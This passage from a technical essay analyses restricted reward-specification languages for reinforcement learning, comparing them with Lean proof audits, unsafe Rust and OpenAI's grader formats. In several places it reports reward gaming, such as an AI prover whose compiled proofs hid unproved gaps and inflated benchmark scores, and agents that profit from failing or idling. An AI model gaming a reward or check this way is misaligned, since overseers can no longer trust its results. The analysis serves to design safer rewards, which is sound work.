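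Zhao and Campos's published formula for a target region, ‖x − A_center‖, needs a correction. It gives the distance from the current value to the centre of the region, which is zero in the middle of the plate and grows towards the edge. Taken literally, it would train the robot to roll the ball away from the centre. The radius of the target minus the distance fits better. It is positive inside the target and negative outside, which matches their definition of robustness as the size of disturbance that a system can withstand without violating its goal. Adding a minus sign to the published formula would also fix the direction, but the reward could then never be positive, and Zhao and Campos describe an agent gaining positive reward by staying in the target.

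Suppose the ball is 0.050 m from the centre and the plate tilts, moving it to (0.027, 0.036), which is 0.045 m from the centre.

1. The automaton stays in *rolling*, because 0.045 is neither below 0.02 nor above 0.09.
2. The *drive* condition has a robustness of 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025. The *avoid* condition has 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.045.
3. The software divides each number by the range of the value it measures, which it estimates by sampling the simulator. If the distance runs from 0 to 0.1125 m, the results are −0.22 and 0.40.
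4. The goal requires both conditions, so the reward is the smaller number, −0.22.

At the old position the reward would have been −0.27, so moving the ball 5 mm inwards improved it by about 0.04. This is a dense reward that nobody had to design. The scaling in step 3 matters when a goal mixes units, because a temperature in the hundreds would otherwise outweigh a position in hundredths of a metre.

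Zhao and Campos needed further corrections in practice. They doubled the slope inside the target to draw the agent in, which raises the reward at the centre of the plate from 0.18 to 0.36. They also limited the reward for each step to between -2 and 2. Scaled values should rarely exceed 1 before doubling, or 2 after it, so the limit probably matters mainly when the sampling has missed part of a value's range.

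The last correction applies to episodes that end early. If an episode ends at step t out of a maximum of T, the agent receives 2(T − t) for success and −2(T − t) for a trap. Microsoft's ball samples mostly limit episodes to 250 steps, so the agent receives −400 if the ball rolls past 0.09 m at step 50. It would have received about −124 if the ball had stayed just inside that line for the remaining 200 steps.

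Without this penalty, an agent that loses reward at every step could do better by failing quickly. The penalty ensures that failing is never better than continuing, because the agent can lose at most 2 per step, or 2(T − t) over the remaining T − t steps, which is what it loses by ending in the trap. This holds for every goal that can be written in the language. But it doesn't cover everything the published driving rewards got wrong, because it only compares crashing with carrying on from the same point and doesn't address whether a risky trip beats staying parked.

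The same arithmetic shows that the *avoid* line has no effect on the reward while the ball is on the safe part of the plate, because the rule for "and" takes the smaller number, and there that is always *drive*. Zhao and Campos acknowledge this kind of masking and planned to try smoother formulas. In the ball task, *avoid* works only by ending the episode with a large penalty.

Another detail of the printed algorithm can't be right. When the automaton stays in a state, the algorithm uses the largest robustness among all transitions out of that state. In *rolling*, these include the transition into *lost*, whose robustness is the distance minus 0.09. If that transition counted, then once the ball was more than 0.055 m from the centre, the agent would get more reward by moving it further out. The deployed software presumably left out trap transitions like this one. Because every customer's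 reward is produced by the same compiler, a mistake in its rules affects all of them, and so does the fix.

### What Zhao and Campos tested

They applied the method to five problems, one of them a drone for which they report no results.

| Problem | Goal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ball on a plate | Drive the ball to within 0.005 m of the centre without losing it | The robot got the ball into the target |
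| Ball on a plate, second version | Minimize the distance to the centre, with 0.01125 m as the acceptable bound | 100 percent goal satisfaction after 90,000 steps, after which the distance kept falling |
| Water tank | Fill to any chosen level from 5 to 95 percent without overflowing or emptying | The tank reached the chosen level |
| Factory logistics | Minimize the cost per product within the available resources | The cost stayed below the preset maximum |
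| Chemical reactor | Bring a concentration close to a reference value without overheating | Success; in a version with *minimize*, the gap fell to 0.08, where 0.25 was acceptable |
| Drone control | Not described | None |

So the compiled rewards can train agents on realistic simulated problems and, for Moab, on a physical robot. The second ball task and the reactor also show why the automaton must let an agent continue after it succeeds.

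The main measure of success was the goal satisfaction rate, which runs from 0 to 1 and has a separate formula for each operator. For *avoid*, it is the share of the maximum episode length that the agent spends outside the forbidden range, so losing the ball after 100 of 250 steps scores 0.4. Engineers can act on this rate more easily than on a total reward of, say, −312, because they can see which objective failed and by how much. But the software computes the rate from the same goal that produced the reward, so an agent that has perfectly learned a badly chosen goal would also score 1.

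Zhao and Campos didn't compare their compiled rewards with hand-written ones, so it is unclear whether the convenience reduces performance. They also didn't compare their method with other ways of turning temporal logic into rewards. They credit the language with "great ease of use" but report no study of users. In the experiment with the suitcase-carrying robot described earlier, people found goals easier to write than rewards but got no more of them right.

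### Users could still write the reward by hand

Inkling never required anyone to use goals. Microsoft's walkthrough for users of the simulation program AnyLogic offered a choice between a goal and a hand-written reward function paired with a function that ends the episode. A project could use either, but not both. Microsoft solved the same toy problem each way and encouraged readers to compare the results.

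The problem is a warehouse. Every 50 days the agent sets a daily order rate between 0 and 50, and it should keep the stock between 1,000 and 3,000 units. The goal is a single *drive* line with that range. The hand-written reward is

max(1 − |stock − 2000| / 1000, −1),

which gives 1 for a stock of 2,000, 0 at either end of the range, and −0.5 for a stock of 3,500. The part before the cap is equal to (1000 − |stock − 2000|) / 1000. That is half the width of the target range minus the distance from its middle, divided by a constant, or the compiler's own formula for *drive* before it doubles the slope. The person who wrote this reward by hand needed nothing that the goal language lacked.

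The two rewards do differ outside the range. The hand-written reward stays at −1 above 4,000 units, so an agent with 5,000 units in stock gets no immediate benefit from reducing it to 4,500. This could happen, because the simulation has no upper limit on stock. The compiled reward would keep rising as stock fell, if the sampling had covered stocks that high.

The three tutorials and seven other Inkling samples in Microsoft's code repository for Moab all train on goals. Only one of the seven, a file for internal experiments, also includes a hand-written reward, which a developer could switch on by deleting two comment marks and disabling the goal.

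That reward is −10 if the ball falls off, 10 if it is within 2 cm of the target point, and 10 × 0.02 / distance anywhere else, which gives 4.4 for the ball in the worked example. The code takes about 40 lines with its helper functions, while the goal takes six. It calculates the ball's speed but never uses it. According to a comment, the reward should be negative when the episode reaches its time limit, but the code doesn't do this. The agent also has no reason to bring the ball closer than 2 cm, because the reward stops increasing there, while the compiled reward keeps rising up to the centre. These three mistakes are minor, and the first two couldn't occur in the goal version.

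The samples are evidence of what Microsoft recommended, but customers may have done something else. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how many customers chose goals, and without that figure nobody can tell whether Inkling met the standard set out earlier.

The closure of Bonsai in October 2023 doesn't settle the matter either. Customers were paying for a language, cloud computing, connections to simulators, and a way to export trained controllers. Any of these could have disappointed them, or Microsoft could have closed a product its users liked. The closure also ended support for both goals and hand-written rewards in Inkling. But it did expose a weakness of languages that depend on a single supplier. Customers who had written goals lost the compiler that interpreted them, whereas a Python reward function can usually move to another training library with modest changes.

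### Where general code remains

Even a customer who wrote only goals depended on ordinary code in the simulator. This is often unavoidable, since the simulator has to compute where the ball goes when the plate tilts. Simulator code can also implement parts of the specification.

Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 3* puts a hole in the plate, 1 cm in radius and centred at (4 cm, 4 cm). It adds one line to the goal, instructing the agent to avoid values of `obstacle_distance` below 1 cm. The simulator computes this distance from the edge of the ball to the edge of the hole. The Inkling file contains only the measurement's name and range.

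With the 2 cm target and the 2 cm ball radius in Microsoft's sample files, the *drive* target slightly overlaps the region that *avoid* forbids. The hole's centre is about 5.7 cm from the centre of the plate, so when the ball is at the point of the target nearest the hole, the gap is only 5.7 − 2 − 1 − 2 = 0.7 cm. The overlap is harmless because the ball can satisfy both conditions at the centre of the plate, where the gap is 2.7 cm. But a tool could detect the overlap only if it had the simulator's formula for `obstacle_distance`. In the original goal, the Inkling file itself calculates the distance from the centre, so a tool can confirm that the target ends at 0.02 m and the forbidden region starts at 0.09 m.

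The simulator can go further and supply the whole reward. Microsoft's *Bonsai Gym* is a library that connected the platform to Python environments with the Gym interface. It automatically copied the environment's own reward into the state under the name `_gym_reward`, and Microsoft suggested that users refer to it in their Inkling functions. That is a Python reward in an Inkling wrapper, although it came in through the hand-written route. As Zhao and Campos define the goal language, a user could also have written this:

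```
maximize Score: State._gym_reward in Goal.RangeAbove(0)
```

This goal is valid and compiles to Gₖ(F(score above 0)), then to an automaton with two states. The robustness of "x above c" is x − c, so with c = 0 the reward at each step is the Python reward, scaled, doubled when positive, and capped at 2. The specification compiles correctly, but the Python code still determines the reward.

The trick is general because ETLTL puts no limit on the function f in f(s) < c, so any reward that depends on the current state can serve as f. A reward that depends on the past can too, if its code keeps its own memory, as a labelling function can. Inkling's built-in arithmetic is more limited than ETLTL's f, but a customer could always move the calculation into the simulator and pass in the result.

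The cap on reward still holds. Whatever the simulator sends, no step can be worth more than 2 or less than −2, and a 250-step episode can't total much more than 500 in either direction. But these limits are the same for every goal, so they give no information about a particular one. The algorithm that found the coffee machine's maximum doesn't apply, because Inkling's transitions produce numbers that depend on the simulator's raw state.

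The symbolic reward machines of Zhou and Li, whose key-and-door example appeared earlier, are a more extreme case. In these machines, both the conditions and the rewards can be arbitrary functions of everything that has happened so far. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that a designer with functions that powerful doesn't strictly need the machine.

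An automaton therefore limits only the information carried between steps. To keep general code out of the reward, a designer also has to restrict what the transitions can test and what rewards they can give. If the rewards are fixed, outside code can at most choose among them, which the standard set out earlier allows. If the transitions can give any number that outside code supplies as the reward, the automaton doesn't restrict the reward.

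### Replacing the labelling function with formulas

Krug and Neider use Zhou and Li's name, "symbolic reward machine", for nearly the opposite design. Each transition in their machines has a fixed reward and a condition in linear arithmetic, which compares weighted sums of the simulator's readings with constants. In the coffee task, the condition "x = 3 and y = 6" would replace the predicate *coffee*, so nobody would have to write a labelling function to say when *coffee* is true.

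There are practical reasons for removing the labelling function. Most standard environments don't come with one, and writing one takes knowledge of the environment. It has to be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each. For example, an ordinary reward machine can't reward the agent for standing on a particular square unless somebody has created a label for that square.

The change also gives tools more information to analyze. Programs called SMT solvers can determine whether any set of readings satisfies a group of linear conditions. Krug and Neider require that exactly one transition apply to each possible reading, and a solver can check this before training. It could also find a transition that never fires, such as one that requires x to be below 3 and above 5. With ordinary predicates, a tool has to allow for impossible combinations, such as being at the coffee machine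 and in the office at once, so the ceilings it calculates can be too high. A solver could rule those combinations out.

Errors also become easier to see. The faulty `entered_goal_room` check described earlier would appear in the machine as "x < 5", next to the reward it triggers. A solver still couldn't check whether the goal room is there, but a reviewer who knows the map could.

Krug and Neider tested the method on two tasks in a 15-by-11 office world, each in a grid version and a continuous version, and on a modified Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. In one office task the agent visits the left inner office, then the right one, then returns to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. When office agents were given the machine in advance and started from the same random seed, they did exactly as well with symbolic machines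 as with ordinary ones, as expected, since the two describe the same reward. Both kinds of agent did better than a learner without memory and a neural network that saw the last 100 observations. Moving the predicates into the language did not reduce performance on these tasks.

They also had software infer the machine from experience, using conditions that give an interval for each reading. It performed optimally on the grids and well, but not optimally, in the continuous worlds. One machine it learned for the continuous office misplaced a room's boundaries by at most a few thousandths of a unit.

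All of these tasks depend on positions and speeds, which suit linear conditions. Even Moab's plate doesn't fit them exactly, though, because linear conditions can only approximate a circle. The designer could approximate the 0.09 m boundary from the inside with a square, which would rule out 36 percent of the safe area, or with an octagon, which would rule out 10 percent. A richer logic could describe the circle exactly. Krug and Neider expect their method to extend to any logic in which a solver can always decide the queries the method requires. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic with squares and products of real numbers is one such logic, but solvers are much slower on it.

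Fixed rewards also rule out the smoothly changing reward that Inkling provides. A designer could approximate it by dividing the plate into rings and giving a slightly larger reward in each ring towards the centre, but this would make the machine longer. Researchers keep extending the automata. For instance, the conditions in Ardon and colleagues' first-order reward machines can cover whole sets of objects, but they still rely on a labelling function.

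Symbolic machines narrow the gap most where the simulator already outputs simple physical quantities. If it outputs only images, somebody still has to supply a classifier, and the condition in the machine becomes "coffee_detected > 0.5". A solver can then reason about the 0.5 threshold, but not about the classifier that produces the value being compared with it.

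## Can a restricted core survive if custom code is marked and audited?

A restricted language can allow ordinary code but confine it to extension points. Each piece of code has a declared name, type and range of permitted values, and is listed for reviewers. The tool that analyses the specification relies on these declarations without reading the code, and the training software has to enforce them.

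### What a tool can learn from a range

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup to a shelf. Delivering the cup pays 10, once, and ends the episode. The designer also wants the robot to hold the cup level, and has a Python function, g, that scores this from camera images. In an invented notation, the specification might be:

```
limit    200 steps
event    delivered   pays 10, ends the episode
custom   g           from level.py, number from 0 to 1, weight 0.1 per step
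```

Without opening `level.py`, a tool can calculate that an episode with no delivery earns at most 200 × 0.1 × 1 = 20. A robot that stands still with a perfectly level cup could earn all 20. A robot that carries the cup perfectly and delivers it on step 50 earns 10 + 5 = 15. The tool can therefore warn that never delivering the cup may earn more reward than delivering it.

At a weight of 0.04, an unfinished episode earns at most 8. Every delivery earns at least 10, so finishing always pays more than not finishing. In general, if finishing pays R, the weight is w, the limit is T steps and g lies between 0 and M, this holds whenever

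w · T · M < R.

Here any weight below 0.05 passes, but that limit also depends on the lower end of g's range. If g could run from −1 to 1, a clumsy delivery on the last step might earn only 10 − 200w while an idle robot earned 200w, so the weight would have to be below 0.025.

A reward can pass this check and still be flawed. At a weight of 0.04, a delivery on step 50 earns at most 12 and a delivery on step 200 earns up to 18, so the robot can gain by delaying. The designer could fix this by penalizing tilt instead of rewarding levelness, adding 0.04 × (g − 1) at each step. Waiting then never increases the total reward. An unfinished episode earns at most 0, and a delivery earns at least 2.

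These calculations assume no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the idle robot's total falls from 8 to about 3.5, but late deliveries also lose value, and one after step 106 could be worth less than idling. The tool can still do the calculation, but the answer depends on how quickly the robot can reach the shelf.

They also assume that software enforces the range during training. Python's obvious way of clipping a number, `max(0, min(1, x))`, turns the special value "not a number" into 1, so a broken camera reading could earn the maximum reward. The software also has to stop a function that hangs and prevent it from changing the simulator, because `level.py` could otherwise move the cup to the shelf itself.

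As with any outside code, the tool cannot check whether g and `delivered` measure what their names suggest. It also cannot check whether the robot is able to keep g at 1 for 200 steps. If the robot can't, the warning is a false alarm. Assuming it can is still reasonable, because training searches for the behavior with the highest reward.

A hurried user can still declare an entire Python reward as a single term called `score`, as in the earlier example. But the tool can now report how much of the largest possible reward comes from outside code, which for `score` is all of it. For the cup, it is 8 out of 18 at a weight of 0.04, and 20 out of 30 at a weight of 0.1.

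### Reinforcement learning systems with this shape

MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks in the dungeon game NetHack, has most of the layers. In an example from MiniHack's *Reward Function*, the agent earns 1 for eating an apple or 2 for wielding a dagger, and either one ends the episode. It loses 1 for standing on a sink. The amounts are fixed, so a tool could verify that no episode earns more than 2. Users can also require events in a set order or combine groups of them, which covers much of what a reward machine does.

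If the built-in events aren't enough, users can write their own event classes in Python. An event that only detects whether something has happened is a predicate, and the reward amount can stay in the core. The last option, `add_custom_reward_fn`, accepts any function that returns a number. MiniHack doesn't require users to declare a range, so a single call removes the ceiling of 2. MiniHack also passes the function the whole environment object, which Python code can normally modify. A reviewer can at least find these calls with a text search.

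Isaac Lab's *Task Design Workflows* describes two ways of writing a task in NVIDIA's software for training simulated robots. In the manager-based workflow, a reward is a list of named terms, each with a function, a weight and parameters. The example is Cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Still running | 1 |
| Failure | −2 |
| Squared angle of the pole from upright | −1 |
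| Speed of the cart | −0.01 |
| Speed of the pole | −0.005 |

These terms have no declared ranges. The angle is in radians, so a pole that hangs straight down has a squared angle of π², or about 9.9. Each step in that position would bring a net penalty of about 8.9, while failing brings a single penalty of 2. Unless a fallen pole ends the episode, an agent that cannot swing it back up would do better to fail on purpose. A tool could warn about this if the angle's range were declared.

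The direct workflow drops the structure. The user writes one class, with what the manual calls "complete freedom", and the class's reward method returns the total. The manual's example computes the same five terms this way, so Cartpole doesn't need that freedom. According to Isaac Lab, the direct workflow runs more efficiently, shows the logic in one place, suits logic that is hard to split up, and will be familiar to users of NVIDIA's older tools. NVIDIA's *Manager Configuration*, part of a course, adds that managers take a bit more time to set up.

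GeneLab's *Managers and MDP Terms* documents another robotics framework that copied the structured pattern to keep each part of a task "named, typed, and discoverable". People can evidently want marked components for tidiness, without any interest in formal analysis.

Simulate, a library from Hugging Face, is stricter. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* describes a reward as a tree. The leaves are conditions from a short menu, such as being near an object, having it in view, or running out of time, and the user joins them with *and*, *or*, *not* and *xor*. The menu has no entry for custom code. A tool could check such a tree for mistakes. For example, *and* triggers only when both of its branches return a positive reward, so it would never trigger with a penalty (a reward with a multiplier of −1) under it.

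Nobody seems to have counted how often users of these systems go beyond the built-in terms, though searching public code would be a start for MiniHack. The only available hint is a configuration for the humanoid robot H1 that ships with Isaac Lab, which Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces. Its penalty for falling comes from the shared library, but its terms for following a commanded speed appear to come from a separate file of Python functions for walking tasks. One example is weak evidence about users in general, but it shows that NVIDIA's own developers added functions when they reached a new kind of task.

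### Lean lists every exception

Mathematicians have a much better developed audit in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. An author can declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and can fill any gap with `sorry`, which Lean turns into an axiom called `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats three axioms as standard and harmless. Any other axiom on the list is an exception that somebody has to justify.

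The command finds things that a text search misses. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran it on every successful proof from three AI provers on four benchmarks. One prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had produced proofs that compiled and contained no visible `sorry`, yet depended on `sorryAx`. A known quirk in one of Lean's proof-search commands had hidden the gap. On PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, the audit changed its results as follows:

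| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The tree search used successful compilation as part of its reward, so these false proofs had influenced the search. The audit removed nothing from the other two provers' results.

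Training pipelines use the same kind of check to reject proofs. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) describe a service that the company Axiom Math built for uses such as reinforcement learning, where a typical step produces thousands of candidate proofs. The service's verifier rejects any proof that contains `sorry`, uses an axiom outside the standard three, or proves a different statement from the one requested. They argue that accepting such proofs would teach the model to game the reward.

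Xin and colleagues compared the verifier with Comparator, a stricter checker, on 1,000 requests from real use. The two agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished in time, rejecting 880. The verifier's median check took 0.97 seconds, compared with 95.7 seconds for Comparator. The verifier doesn't recheck everything from scratch, so someone could craft a proof to fool it, but Xin and colleagues found no such proofs in the sample.

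An audit can miss a misleading definition, as Rute (2025) showed on the Lean community's forum with a "proof" that 1 + 0 = 0. The file redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication, which makes the statement true. It uses no suspicious axiom, so `#print axioms` reports nothing wrong. A function named `level` that measures something else would pass a reward audit in the same way. Comparator catches the trick by comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, but a reward designer rarely has a trusted definition of `level` to compare with.

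Most mathematics needs no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, so a pipeline can reject all others and lose very little. Rute has written that every additional axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Reward languages lack this advantage, because one that rejected all custom code could not check whether the cup is level.

### Rust lives with exceptions

The programming language Rust is a closer comparison, because its users can't do without exceptions to its rules. Its compiler guarantees, among other things, that a program never reads memory it has already released. Controlling hardware or calling a library written in C requires operations the compiler can't check. Programmers put these in a block marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for them. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?*, by Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, summarises the usual advice, which is to write such code sparingly,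 make it easy to review, and hide it behind an interface that ordinary code can safely call.

Rust programmers mostly keep unsafe code short and limited to a small part of each package. In the packages that Astrauskas and colleagues examined, three quarters of the unsafe blocks compiled to 21 or fewer of the compiler's internal instructions. In 92.3 percent of packages, at most a tenth of the code was unsafe. Programmers most often wrote unsafe code to work with other languages, which resembles a reward language's need to call a simulator or an image classifier.

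The share of crates with unsafe code has also fallen. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) put it at 29 percent in September 2018. Astrauskas and colleagues found 23.6 percent in January 2020, and the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* gives 19.1 percent for May 2024. The counts used different methods, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but they don't suggest that use of a permitted escape hatch has to grow until it dominates.

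Programmers who never write `unsafe` themselves usually still depend on code that uses it. Evans and colleagues found that 38 percent of crates had no unsafe code of their own but relied on crates that did. Only 27 percent had none in either their own code or their dependencies, and even this figure treats Rust's standard library as safe, although it contains plenty of unsafe code. Popular crates were more exposed to unsafe code than average.

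Rust is still much safer in practice than the languages it replaces. Google (2025) reports that Android's Rust code has, for its size, about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities as its C and C++ code. The Rust code is presumably newer and may do different jobs, so the language may not explain the whole difference. The marked parts can still fail. The Hacker News (2025) describes a flaw in Android's Rust code that could have let attackers run their own programs, which Google fixed before any public release.

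Marking a block shows where the risk comes from, but the damage can appear in unmarked code. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had AI agents audit 19 widely used Rust crates, most of which wrap C or C++ libraries or the operating system. The agents found 213 bugs that could make a program's behaviour unpredictable, and code with no block marked unsafe could trigger all but 22 of them. In one, a function for remote logins returns text, and calling the function again releases the memory that holds it. A program that then prints the first text reads released memory, even though none of the program's own code is marked unsafe.

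The mistake was in the interface, which stated guarantees that the code underneath did not meet. The same mistake can occur in a declaration that g lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the current image and measures levelness. Training software can enforce the range, but a reviewer has to check the other two claims.

Such reviews are becoming cheap. The median audit by Momeu and Sen cost $42, and these crates are far bigger than a typical reward function. Maintainers had fixed 24 of the 78 problems reported to them and rejected none. In a controlled study, however, the agents looked only for kinds of defect they already knew about. Unless asked, they never found a new case of an unsafe function whose documentation omitted a condition that callers must meet. An auditor of `level.py` would probably have to ask directly whether a tilted cup can score well.

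Conventional analysis produces more false alarms. In *UnsafeChecker*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a checker for unsafe code on more than 100,000 crates and reviewed a random sample of about 10,000. The checker gave 1,736 distinct warnings in the sample. The researchers confirmed 114 bugs in 83 crates by writing programs that triggered them, but they didn't investigate every warning, so there may be more. In a separate test on known vulnerabilities, about half of the checker's alerts were correct.

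### What happens when every specification has marked code?

Marking custom code helps reviewers only if custom code is unusual. Nearly every new reward needs some new measurement, so nearly every specification could end up with custom code, and reviewers would learn to ignore the marks. In Isaac Lab, the mark is already of little use because every term, built-in or not, is a Python function with a weight.

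Experience with Rust supports part of this objection. Evans and colleagues recount that Actix, a popular web framework, contained more than 100 faulty uses of `unsafe`, all marked. The community discovered them only after a worried user posted about them. But Rust also shows that exceptions can be common without making the language pointless. Most Rust programs depend on unsafe code, though few programmers write any, because most of it is in a small number of shared libraries.

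A reward language could copy this with a shared library of reviewed measurements, such as distances, contacts and test results. Reviewers could then concentrate on new code. The list should also separate code by what it controls. Functions that return yes or no need less attention than functions that return a number, and functions whose number can outweigh the main goal need the most.

Counting extension points alone would backfire. *Crustify* (2026) compares two crates of similar length that wrap the same C library. One has 2,097 unsafe blocks and the other 1,004, but the first has more partly because it puts every unsafe operation in its own narrow block, which is easier to review. A team required to limit its extension points could merge ten small functions into one big one that is harder to review.

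### What an audit should record, and who can refuse

Momeu and Sen's agents had to follow rules for reporting a bug: one cause per report, stored evidence such as a program that triggers it, and no claim beyond what the evidence shows. Without these rules, at most 51 percent of their reports met that standard, and with them at least 74 percent did. An audit of an extension point needs similar discipline. For the cup, the record might look like this:

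| What to record | Entry for g |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the code and everything it imports | `level.py` and the image classifier it loads |
| What it reads, remembers and can change | Reads the current image, keeps no memory, cannot touch the simulator |
| Range, and what enforces it | 0 to 1, clipped, with invalid readings scored as 0 |
| Largest share of the possible reward | 8 out of 18 |
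| Evidence that it measures what its name suggests | Saved images of level and tilted cups, with their scores |
| Who approved it, and for which training runs | A named reviewer other than the author |

Most of these entries could use a fixed vocabulary, which would let a tool check them for gaps. Rust offers some evidence that this could work. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) proposes a set of standard tags for the conditions that callers of unsafe functions must meet. The tags can express those conditions for 96.1 percent of the 516 public unsafe functions examined in the standard library. The evidence about what g measures is harder to standardise because it depends on the task.

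The record has little effect unless somebody can stop a training run because of it, and that person shouldn't be the author of the code. Evans and colleagues found a Rust library that banned unsafe code and then overrode the ban for individual functions. In Lean, whoever runs the check decides which gaps to allow. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes an optional list of permitted gaps, which the caller supplies separately from the proof, so a prover cannot create an exception by writing one into its answer.

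The timing of the refusal also matters. *h1* (2026), an AI prover, may use `sorry` freely while it explores, but the final check rejects any proof that contains it. A similar rule would suit reward designers, who mostly work by trial and error. They could attach any code to short experiments, but the software that launches long or important runs would reject rewards with unreviewed functions, missing ranges, or custom terms that can outweigh the goal.

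MiniHack and Isaac Lab accept any function the user supplies, so a team would have to build this gate itself. A large company could put it in the system that allocates computing time. The tool's warning about the idle robot is still useful to a doctoral student who writes the reward, launches the run and reads the results, but the student can ignore it because nobody else can refuse the run.

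## Can a cap on expressiveness be kept?

The owner of a language can refuse some rewards in advance by capping what a specification may contain. A doctoral student working alone couldn't ignore such a cap, because the tool would reject anything over it. Designers can cap several things:

| What the cap covers | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Only addition and multiplication | Paying the larger of two scores |
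| Nesting | At most two levels of "eventually" | "Coffee, then the mail, then the office" |
| Automaton states | Three | The same errand, which needs four |
| Number of extension points | Two custom functions | A third custom function |
| Share of the reward | Custom code can change the total by at most a fifth | Rewards that custom code mostly decides |

A resource limit restricts time, memory or code size instead. A faster computer would let more Python functions finish within a two-minute limit, but it wouldn't let a three-state machine describe the errand. Limits on code size are harder to separate from caps on expressiveness, since a tight enough one would rule out some rewards, but in practice they are loose. The Python version of the coffee reward takes about 260 characters, so the 256 kB limit OpenAI has used would fit roughly a thousand copies.

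### A small language for grading answers

OpenAI has offered a restricted reward language as part of reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that lets customers further train its models on their own tasks. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which scores each answer. The platform then trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

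Customers configure graders in JSON, a plain format for structured data. OpenAI's *Graders* describes three declarative types:

- A string check compares two pieces of text and returns 0 or 1. It can test whether they match, whether they differ, or whether one contains the other, with or without regard to capitals.
- A text similarity grader returns a number from 0 to 1, using a standard measure such as BLEU.
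- A score model grader asks a language model for a number and clips it to a range that the customer declares.

A multigrader combines several of these with a formula. The formula can use five operators (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers) and eight functions (`min`, `max`, `abs`, `floor`, `ceil`, `exp`, `sqrt` and `log`). It has no loops, memory or conditionals.

The language can still express some conditions without an "if". Multiplying a score by a yes-or-no result (1 or 0) gives the score only when the result is yes, so a reward can include credit for reasoning only when the tests pass. Rounding down can create a threshold. If `name` is a similarity score between 0 and 1, then `floor(name / 0.9)` is 1 when the similarity is at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

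OpenAI also bans putting one multigrader inside another. This barely limits what a customer can express, because they can copy the inner formula into the outer one. If `contact` stands for `(name + email) / 2`, then `0.7 * contact + 0.3 * tone` becomes `0.7 * (name + email) / 2 + 0.3 * tone`. A cap on nesting hardly restricts arithmetic, though it does restrict temporal logic, where each further stage of a task needs another level of nesting.

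### What a wrong email can earn

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model has to extract a person's name and email address. A similarity grader scores the name, so that a small misspelling costs little, and a string check requires the email to match exactly. The formula is the average:

grade = (name + email) / 2

Suppose the correct answer is John Doe, john.doe@gmail.com, and the model returns Jon Doe with the wrong address. The usual similarity ratio is twice the number of characters the two names share in order, divided by their combined length, which gives 14/15, or about 0.93. The wrong address scores 0, so the grade is the average of the two scores, about 0.47. If the model had spelled the name correctly but still returned the wrong address, the grade would be 0.5.

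A correct email with a completely wrong name also earns 0.5. OpenAI says that getting the email exactly right is important, and gives ranges of 0 to 0.5 for a wrong email and 0.5 to 1 for a correct one. But the worst answer with the right email gets the same grade as the best answer with the wrong one.

A tool could find this tie without seeing any answers. It would set `email` to 0 and compute the formula's maximum, then set `email` to 1 and compute the minimum. With `0.8 * email + 0.2 * name`, these are 0.2 and 0.8, so any answer with the right email scores higher than any answer with a wrong one. With `email * (1 + name) / 2`, an answer with a wrong email scores 0, so a model that never gets an email right would get no reward for improving its names. The tool can't choose between these formulas, but it can show the designer what rewards each one gives.

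The same arithmetic works for any formula in the language. Its estimates may be too wide when a grader appears more than once, but never too narrow. It would also flag a formula such as `log(name)`, which has no finite value when the similarity is 0.

### Python beside the menu

A string check treats 1 and 1.0 as different answers. OpenAI notes this problem in an example where a model must call a tool with the right arguments, and suggests using a similarity grader or a language model instead. Neither compares numbers well. A new operator for "equal within a tolerance" would solve the problem and keep the language analysable, but a customer who needs one today can more easily write the comparison in Python, because OpenAI also offers a Python grader.

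The customer writes a function called `grade`, which receives the model's answer and the reference data and returns a number. It can run arbitrary code, subject to these limits:

- 256 kB of source code
- 2 minutes of running time
- 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space
- two processor cores
- no network access

OpenAI preinstalls 16 packages, including ones for chemistry, biology and database queries. The list is a fair guide to why customers need code, and nearly all the packages are for measurement. OpenAI's sample function, however, only measures how closely the answer resembles the reference, using the same RapidFuzz library as the built-in fuzzy match. Greenblatt makes the more general point in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* (2025) that, in training, a Python grader can reproduce everything the similarity grader does.

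The limits protect OpenAI from runaway costs and stop a grader from sending data elsewhere. They say very little about the reward:

| Question before training | Formula over built-in graders | Python grader |
|---|---|---|
| Will grading finish? | Yes | Yes, or the platform stops it |
| Can the grader contact another server? | The customer's formula can't | No |
| What is the most a wrong email can earn? | 0.5 in the example | No general answer |
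| Does the same answer always get the same grade? | Yes, if no language model does the scoring | Not if the code uses random numbers or the clock |
| Can one part of the grade outweigh another? | The formula shows it | No general answer |

A short function can be impossible to analyse in practice. For example, a grader might return 1 only if the answer's SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, equals a given value. This grader takes a few lines of code and runs almost instantly, but no publicly known method can feasibly find an answer that scores 1 or show that none exists.

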